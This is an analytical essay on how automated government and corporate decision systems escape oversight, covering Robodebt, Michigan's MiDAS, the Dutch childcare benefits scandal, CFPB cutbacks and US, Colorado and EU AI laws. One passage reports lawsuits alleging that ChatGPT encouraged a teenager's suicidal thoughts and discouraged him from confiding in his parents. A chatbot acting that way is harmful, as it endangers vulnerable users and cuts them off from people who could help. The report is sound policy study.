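An examiner can look for this pattern in a lender's records of everyone who applied, as New York's financial regulator did after customers accused the Apple Card of bias against women. This work is difficult because US rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so examiners often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

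Until 2026 the CFPB could use such statistics to challenge a policy that applied the same rules to everyone but put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, which US lawyers call disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the agency would stop doing so under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and some state laws still cover disparate impact. But applicants don't have the data to look for disparate impact themselves, so they can't take over from the federal examiners who have stopped.

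### US supervision in 2025 and 2026

The rule was part of a much larger retreat by the CFPB. In February 2025 its acting directors ordered staff to stop nearly all work. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the agency's inspector general, found that complaints did not reach companies from 11 to 27 February because the CFPB had sent a termination notice to the contractor that ran the complaint database. The staff who would have noticed were under orders not to work and did not discover the problem until 3 March. Examiners were not due to start new examinations until May 2026.

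On 1 December 2026, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The CFPB had started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The CFPB described the changes as a way to reduce the regulatory burden and respect the legal limits on its powers.

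Complaints reached a record high while examinations fell. The CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, according to Bracken (2026), in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*. Many of them were probably spurious. Political scientists who favour "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, assume that someone will respond to them, but the agency that could act on these was withdrawing.

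The CFPB also made its remaining work harder to see. In June 2026 it removed supervisory reports from its website (Berry, 2026, *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*). Other companies could have learned from those reports which practices examiners objected to. In August the agency announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints because it considered them misleading and of little benefit. Consumer advocates warned that the public would find it harder to spot patterns of misconduct (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

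These changes drew uneven attention. Demonstrators gathered outside the CFPB's headquarters in February 2025, and consumer news outlets discussed whether complaining was still worthwhile. The disparate impact rule is harder to explain than a plan to dismiss most of the agency's staff, and much of its detailed coverage came from law firms and specialist publications.

ProPublica's March 2026 investigation shows how much a good news story could achieve. Sheppard had sued the three bureaus in January, and TransUnion settled with her shortly after the story appeared. ProPublica later reported that four Democratic senators had demanded data from the bureaus on disputes, staffing and their dealings with the CFPB. As members of the minority party, the senators could not force the CFPB to resume its examinations. Court orders had more effect and blocked most of the planned dismissals.

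## Why did failing welfare systems run for years before they were stopped?

Courts did more than publicity to end Robodebt, Australia's benefit debt scheme. A newspaper explained its central error in January 2017, but the government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court. Systems for unemployment benefits in Michigan and childcare benefits in the Netherlands also harmed tens of thousands of people. Few people know that agencies use software to assess benefit claims, but in all three cases some officials or lawyers saw the problem well before anyone fixed it.

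### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, whereas the tax office had only a total for the year or for each job. Compliance officers used to investigate mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, recipients had to explain them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported in 2017 that if recipients didn't respond or left gaps, the software filled in the missing fortnights with an average of the tax office's figure.

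Averaging creates false debts for people whose earnings vary. Suppose a simplified benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and receives the full $550 each time. Her income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software assumes she earned that much while she was on benefits, so it calculates

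$$\text{debt} = 13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = \$5{,}525$$

She actually owes nothing. But a man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed for half the year and hid his earnings while claiming would owe $5,525. The tax office would have the same annual total for both, and only fortnightly records would show the difference. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so the woman might have needed payslips from an employer that had since closed. The department also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts.

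Many people on benefits have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, noted in Austaxpolicy that the method worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme started. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Some staff at Human Services, which made the payments, also had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who was uneasy in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with legal experts or outsiders.

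The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal doubts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

Press criticism grew at the end of 2016, as the department sent far more letters. In the *Sydney Morning Herald* on 6 January 2017, Peter Martin explained that dividing annual wages by 26 overstated what people had earned while on benefits, and that issuing a debt notice without evidence of a debt would break the law. The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, sent the article to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services. Tudge told his staff that it had the "clearest critique", but assured Turnbull that the department did not simply apply an average. Ministers therefore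 had an accurate account of the fault within days of the first big wave of coverage.

A manager at Human Services later testified that she had suggested treating the situation as a major incident and re-examining the scheme's assumptions. She said her superior angrily dismissed the idea.

The Ombudsman had already begun an investigation, and the department paused the scheme to improve how it dealt with recipients. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and made eight recommendations to make it fairer and easier to use. The scheme then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. As late as April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations, but averaging was still unlawful.

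Some claimants won their appeals. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit cases, ruled several times that average income alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these rulings or change its method. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other claimants could not rely on them.

Claimants then sued in the Federal Court, whose rulings the department could not ignore. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a government solicitor advised in March that the scheme was probably unlawful, and that the department dropped Masterton's debt, which avoided a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that aspects of income averaging did not comply with the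 law. The government announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, and eight days later it conceded Amato's case.

In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected roughly A$750 million.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. According to the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court judgment, MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and could spread a worker's earnings from any part of a three-month period evenly over the whole period. A worker who had reported no income for some of those weeks then appeared to be hiding income.

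MiDAS makes the same mistake as Robodebt by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. A man who earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and is then laid off appears to earn $500 a week throughout. If he claims benefits for the last seven weeks and truthfully reports no wages, MiDAS flags all seven reports as false.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information, and gave him ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. If the claimant didn't reply, or chose certain answers, MiDAS ruled that he had committed fraud, and no official had to look at the case. Michigan could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. If he had received $300 a week, he could owe $2,100 plus a penalty of $8,400, before interest.

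Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. By the time the article was published, the agency had rechecked 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%.

A fuller review in 2017 showed that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement did not make the decisions reliable.

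Lawyers who represented unemployed workers noticed a surge of unfounded fraud cases and complained to the authorities. Claimants sued in April 2015 with support from a car workers' union, and news outlets began to investigate. The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but it did not promptly reopen the old ones. Some people had already lost wages or tax refunds to collectors, and a few had gone bankrupt. They waited until 2017 or later for their money.

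### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents have to show later that they used and paid for the care. From 2013, the authority used a risk selection model to decide which applications officials should check. The model scored each application by comparing it with past ones that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores without knowing why the model had selected them. Until October 2018, one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory.

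Checking one group more often than another can make it look more dishonest when it isn't. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents apply, and 10% of each group have a flaw in their paperwork. If the model selects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second for checks, officials will find about 20 flawed applications in the first group and 5 in the second. Anyone who looks only at these results might conclude that the first group cheats four times as often. A model trained on these results could reproduce this error.

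The harm was so severe because the tax authority recovered benefits on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority treated her as entitled to nothing for the whole year. If childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000 and she could document only €900 of the remaining €1,000, she would have to repay all €9,000. A proportional rule would reduce her benefit by 1%, or €90.

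The software was only part of the cause. Many victims came to the authority's attention when officials investigated childminding agencies and treated all of an agency's clients as suspects. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. By 2025 the Dutch government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, had been challenging the authority since 2014. In March 2017 one of the authority's own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the families. Her managers did not follow the advice, and Parliament did not learn of her memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families in August 2017. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws made the affair widely known from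 September 2018.

The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld all-or-nothing recovery for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. It later admitted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry report, blamed ministers, Parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

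### How long correction took

The table counts a system as corrected when the agency stopped applying the faulty rule to new cases. Repaying the victims took longer everywhere.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 (risk model) |
| First dated internal warning | November 2014 | Date unclear | March 2017 |
| Wide press coverage | January 2017 | April 2015 | September 2018 |
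| Correction | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| From warning to coverage | 26 months | Unknown | 18 months |
| From coverage to correction | 34 months | 4 months | 13 months |

These dates are approximate. Australian papers ran some critical stories before January 2017, and the Dutch Ombudsman's report was public a year before the affair became national news. Palmen was probably not the first Dutch official to have doubts, so the delay in the Netherlands may have been longer than 18 months.

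Robodebt ran for longer after the press exposed it than before, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to stopping it. Wide coverage took longer to come in the Netherlands, where better access for journalists or inspectors in 2014 might have saved many families from harm.

MiDAS was stopped soonest, for reasons that may have little to do with the press. The claimants' lawsuit was in a federal court from the start, and the unemployment programme relied on federal money and rules. Michigan could also restore human review and keep its data matching, whereas Australia would have lost most of its expected savings by restoring human review.

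### Why publicity did not stop Robodebt

Robodebt's victims had little political power because they were mostly poor, did not know one another and had no large organisation behind them. The government expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion and wanted to be seen as tough on welfare fraud. In December 2016 Tudge warned on television that people who owed money might go to prison. Politicians who thought most voters were against the people complaining had little to gain by answering them, unlike the legislators in McCubbins and Schwartz's theory.

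Public attention can even make a system harsher, as it did in the Netherlands. In 2013 a television report revealed that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits for people who did not live in the country. Parliament demanded tougher action against fraud, and the tax authority set up the team that later pursued innocent parents.

Reversing the burden of proof also helped Robodebt survive. Officials had previously needed evidence before claiming a debt, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it. Recipients who didn't find their old payslips paid. When recipients did find them, the department recalculated the debt and they had less reason to go on complaining, so each successful complaint removed one false debt without changing the method. Similarly, the department dropped Masterton's debt before the court could rule.

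Complaints were a poor guide to the number of victims. According to Parliament of Australia records, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about the scheme in the five months to March 2017, at the height of the publicity. The scheme eventually made unlawful claims against more than a thousand times as many people. Some of them complained to the department or their member of Parliament instead, but many must have assumed that the government's figures were right.

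Finally, officials defended the scheme, and the public could not easily tell who was right. They argued that the department had averaged incomes for decades. This was partly true, but earlier officials had usually looked for other evidence first. After April 2017, the scheme's defenders could also answer critics with the Ombudsman's independent findings, so in this respect an investigation that officials had misled was worse than none. The minister's office also responded to criticism with claimants' personal information. A passage from the inquiry's report, quoted by North Coast Voices, criticises the office for covertly feeding such material to the press. Such leaks might well have made other claimants hesitate to speak to reporters.

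Publicity still prompted the Ombudsman's investigation and improvements to the letters and website. Campaigners collected hundreds of stories online, which showed people they were not alone, and legal aid lawyers looked for a case that could test the averaging method in court. Without the coverage, the lawsuits might have come later or not at all. But the government avoided saying whether averaging was legal through almost three years of public argument, until a court forced it to answer.

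### South Africa's relief grant

Litigation can also be slow. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million people with little or no income. The social security agency, SASSA, uses software to check applicants against government databases and bank records. In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue that these checks wrongly exclude people because no human looks at how they live. For instance, money a sister sends for a funeral can look like income in a bank record.

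The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of them unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living and gradually increase the grant.

The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' claims that the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion is 33% and that SASSA's appeal process rejects 99% of appeals. If both figures are right, either very few wrongly refused people appeal or the appeals are not catching the errors, as would happen if SASSA rechecked the same faulty record.

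The hearing on 25 August 2026 covered much more than software. The Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*), and a judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends the order, so 22 months after they won, the applicants were still waiting for most of what the High Court had granted.

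The case also delayed another reform, a permanent income support policy. The government had completed work on it, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment. When a court decides a faulty data check and a large spending question together, the government has a strong reason to keep fighting the case, even if it could fix the data check separately.

### Reforms by the end of 2026

Michigan agreed to broad changes in 2017, including human review of every fraud finding, and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency then chose Deloitte, a consulting company, to replace MiDAS for $78 million. These changes corrected one system but did not assign an outside inspector to check the next one regularly.

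The Netherlands has come closer to routine inspection. Its data protection authority has had a unit that coordinates the supervision of algorithms since 2023, and the country has created a public algorithm register. In 2022 the Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, examined nine government algorithms that it had chosen itself, without waiting for a scandal. Six did not meet its basic requirements. But nine is a small share of the algorithms in use. In 2023 it was again journalists who revealed that the student finance agency's fraud checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million to repay students.

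Australia held the most thorough inquiry, a royal commission, which can compel witnesses to testify. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would disclose their use of automation and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but accepting these two committed it only to consider acting.

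The first reforms were to existing oversight. The *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman with investigations as best they can. The government also changed its budget process so that ministers learn of legal doubts about a proposal. These measures address the deception that protected Robodebt, and the Ombudsman would probably have reached a different conclusion in 2017 with full information. But they don't require anyone to inspect a system before people complain.

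The government has been slow to develop a framework for automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the government announced that it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

A similar problem appeared in aged care, where for most of a year an automated tool determined how much support older Australians received at home. Assessors could not override it even when they thought it was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports complaints that people had lost support although their health was getting worse. The government agreed to a change only after the complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate. Even then, staff could correct only results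 that were "clearly incorrect". Oversight came faster than it did with Robodebt, but it still depended on complaints.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill to implement the royal commission's two proposals. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that governments should check computers' work without waiting for the public to complain. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks of a system before using it, explain its decisions and let staff override it in high-risk cases. The bill would also let the Ombudsman audit systems. This would give Australia a legal basis for routine inspections, but the Ombudsman would need staff and money to carry them out. The bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

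## Have lawmakers treated chatbots and back-office decisions differently?

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, more than three years after its royal commission reported on Robodebt. US states have moved much faster on chatbots. In 2026, eleven states passed chatbot laws, while Colorado repealed the first broad state law on back-office decisions before it took effect. The EU postponed its main duties for back-office systems that year, but most of its chatbot rules started on time.

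These events suggest that lawmakers regulate software that voters can see. But most American chatbot laws provide for little inspection, and some rules on back-office decisions advanced in the same years with hardly any publicity.

### Companion chatbots and the deaths of young users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them.

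Both families found the conversations and quoted them in their lawsuits. They could show judges, reporters and legislators what the software had written, which few victims of Robodebt or MiDAS could do. In September 2025, parents from both families testified to a US Senate subcommittee. A month later, California's governor signed one of the first laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user.

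Early in 2026, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) counted more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) later counted 98 bills in 34 states and lists high-profile incidents as one of the concerns behind them. Most of those bills have not become law. The tracker lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, five from 2025 and eleven from 2026. Lead sponsors came from both parties, including Republicans in Georgia and Nebraska and Democrats in Connecticut and Washington.

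Twelve of the 15 states have laws on companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force by September 2026, and the other nine would start in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must at least refer those users to a crisis service.

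Ten of the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. Companies must generally take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid making children emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and give parents some control over privacy and screen time. Connecticut also forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot was capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources.

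States have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Florida is not among the twelve states with a companion-chatbot law, so it evidently sued on other legal grounds.

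### Colorado's 2024 AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered software that made or substantially influenced important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education and government services. Companies that developed or used such software had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software unlawfully disadvantages people because of traits such as race, sex or disability. Byte Back (2026) describes the act as the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on these companies.

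No scandal like the chatbot deaths prompted the Act, which passed in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and lawmakers kept trying to revise it afterwards, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had no plans to enforce it that summer anyway, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

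Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. The legislature also finished work on its chatbot bill on 12 May, after almost three months of debate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Polis signed that bill on 29 May, joined by students and community groups who had campaigned for it. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) calls the chatbot law the country's strongest child safety law of its kind. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

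The table compares the main duties in the 2024 Act with those in its replacement.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but older discrimination law still applies |
| Checks by the organisation | Risk-management programme and annual impact assessments | Neither |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | The decision and the software's role in it |
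| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Organisations with under 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No general exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, often after 60 days to fix the problem |

Suppose a landlord's screening software gives a tenant a low score after attaching someone else's eviction to her name. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord must already have told her that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the landlord refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the software's role and tell her how to get more information, including the software's name, its developer and the sources of her data. She can have the eviction record corrected, but the Act doesn't require anyone to correct a score.

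She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision, consider the available evidence and not simply defer to the software. As written, this protects her better than a clerk who approves a recommendation without reading the file. But the landlord has to offer a review only to the extent commercially reasonable, and the Act doesn't let her sue if the landlord refuses.

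The 2026 Act is stronger than the old one in a few respects. It drops the exemption for organisations with fewer than 50 employees, as the compliance company GLACIS (2026) notes. It also stops software suppliers and their customers from using contracts to shift liability for their own discriminatory acts, and Holland & Knight (2026) says contracts need immediate review as a result. Suppliers must give customers the information needed to explain a decision, although they can withhold trade secrets. This should make it easier for an official handling an appeal to learn what the software did.

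PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has improved its approach. This is fair to say of applicants' rights, most of which survived, but the state removed the duties that would have worked without a complaint. The 2024 Act required a lender to look for discrimination across all its applicants and let the attorney general demand to see the assessment. Now the process mostly starts with a refused applicant, who can examine only her own case.

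The new Act may also miss some of the systems that have caused the most harm. It covers public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. Unless a court reads that exclusion narrowly, a program like MiDAS could fall outside the Act.

### The EU's new timetable

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include stand-alone software used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Suppliers of this software must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and design it so that people can supervise it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

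The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the compliance date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices to August 2028. The Regulation attributes the change to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

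The postponement also lets more systems qualify for an existing exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that version without meeting them. Software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it hasn't changed, so a benefits agency could use a new system for almost three years before the duties apply.

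Most transparency duties, including the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, still began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. But companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content in a form that other software can detect.

The Regulation also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company can break either ban even if it did not intend its system for this purpose, if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans followed a scandal around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children and posted them on the social network X, where any user could see the harm. The bans took effect within a year, on 2 December 2026.

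Most chatbots, however, have to meet only the transparency duties and avoid the banned uses, whereas a credit-scoring system will face much heavier requirements if they take effect as planned. A company can display a notice without waiting for a technical standard, but a supplier of scoring software has more reason to want a standard, because it must show that its data are good enough and that its customers' staff can supervise the system.

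The Regulation makes one useful change for back-office systems. More organisations may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if they have no other effective way to do it and follow strict safeguards. The Regulation gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits. The change doesn't require any organisation to look for bias.

### Back-office rules that made progress

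California's new rules are the best evidence that states still regulate back-office decisions. The rules, which the state's privacy agency finished writing in 2025, will require businesses that use software for important decisions about work, credit, housing, education or health care to tell people in advance, explain the software's logic on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. They take effect on the same day as Colorado's, a date that Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the real start of compliance for automated decisions.

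The California rules are narrower than Colorado's. They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's Act can apply when a score has more than a trivial influence on a human's decision. California's agency first proposed a wider definition and narrowed it after businesses and the governor, Gavin Newsom, objected. But the agency is a permanent regulator and can audit businesses, so it could check their software before anyone complains.

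In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of software to discipline or fire workers. He signed the companion-chatbot law the same month, which fits the supposed contrast between chatbots and back-office decisions. But he also vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, despite public concern about children, because he thought it might lead to a ban on minors using such tools.

Insurance regulators have made progress with even less publicity. Insurance, like trading and aviation, already had permanent regulators with the power to question companies. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using algorithms or outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate. Insurers must test for this and report to the state's insurance commissioner, who began with life insurance and later extended the rules to car and health insurance. Colorado's 2026 Act treats insurers subject to the 2021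 law as already compliant. About half the states have also adopted guidance from the national association of insurance regulators, under which examiners may ask insurers how they govern and test their AI.

Hiring is another exception. Illinois has required employers to tell workers about certain uses of AI since January 2026, and New York City requires audits of some hiring software.

Bills on personalised pricing also spread quickly. Companies can use a shopper's data to estimate how much she will pay and set a price just for her. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe personalised pricing as probably the fastest-growing subject of state AI bills early in 2026, and New York passed a disclosure law in 2025. The software is hidden and nobody has died because of it, but everyone buys things, and a reporter can reveal the practice by asking several people to look up the same product at the same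 time. Back-office software can evidently attract legislators' attention when outsiders can show what it does.

These exceptions make it hard to compare the number of laws on chatbots with the number on back-office decisions. The tracker's 16 laws are a reasonable total for chatbots, but no equivalent tracker covers back-office decisions, and any count would depend on which laws are included. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found twelve bills in eight states that would let people appeal automated decisions, and none had passed when they wrote. They also point out that many states' general privacy laws already let people opt out of some automated decisions or question them. Counting only appeal laws suggests a wide gap, but if the privacy laws are included, back-office decisions may be the subject of at least as many laws as chatbots.

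The fairest comparison is between new laws from the same period. In 2025 and 2026, chatbot laws spread much faster than broad laws on back-office decisions, which remained rare. Colorado weakened the most ambitious of these broad laws.

### Why the chatbot laws spread faster

The content of the chatbot laws is good evidence that public attention mattered. All twelve companion-chatbot laws deal with suicidal users, and ten give minors extra protection. These provisions closely match the complaints of Setzer's and Raine's parents. Legislators who simply wanted to regulate a popular technology might have started with wrong answers to legal or medical questions, for example.

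Public attention doesn't explain why the 2024 Colorado Act passed, since no comparable event preceded it. Its supporters got a broad law through the legislature but could not protect it from two years of objections by businesses. This partly fits Culpepper's argument that business has more influence when few voters are interested. But the public could follow the dispute over the Act, which made the local television news and was part of a special session of the legislature. Even so, no bereaved parent or ruined claimant came to represent the case for keeping the Act.

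Sympathy for children is difficult to separate from public attention, because the same deaths produced both. Sympathy probably explains why the laws protect minors so much better than adults. But the pricing bills show that legislators can act quickly without child victims. And sympathy did not help the Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits, at least while officials were calling them fraudsters.

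Cost to business explains well which duties survived in Colorado. The 2024 Act's risk programmes and assessments were expensive, and the law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses criticised both. The legislature dropped them and kept the cheaper notices. A chatbot law imposes costs mainly on the companies that offer chatbots. A law on automated decisions can affect any employer, landlord or lender that uses scoring software, so many more organisations have a reason to lobby against it.

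Businesses are still lobbying, even under the weaker Act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months after Colorado publishes its final rules. Crenshaw also objected to parts of the draft chatbot rules, so business opposition isn't limited to back-office regulation. In Europe, dozens of large companies asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the EU adopted a shorter postponement a year later.

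Lawmakers also found automated decisions hard to define. Colorado's new Act excludes 14 technologies, including calculators and spell-checkers, and nine kinds of decision or activity. Software counts only if it "materially influences" a decision, and the Chamber wants the attorney general to interpret that phrase more narrowly. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum asks Colorado to make its definitions consistent with those in the state's privacy law.

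Defining what the law covers is difficult, but that can't be the main reason for weakening the 2024 Act, because the replacement covers almost the same subjects and needs an equally complicated definition. Chatbot laws have definitional problems too. Tobey and colleagues found that five states cover almost any software that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only chatbots that form a continuing relationship with the user.

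Federal pressure worked against Colorado's Act in particular. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cited Colorado's Act as an example of harmful regulation and called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. A legislator who wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government therefore had good reason to choose a bill about children and chatbots.

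The timing in Colorado supports this explanation, since legislators introduced the replacement four days after the federal court's order. But they had been trying to revise the Act since 2024, and they had already postponed it once, four months before Trump's order. Federal pressure probably made the replacement more urgent and weakened the old Act's defenders, but it didn't start the retreat. An American executive order also can't explain much of the EU's delay. Trump's order would have exempted state rules on how state governments use AI, so legislators have little excuse for neglecting software in their own benefits agencies.

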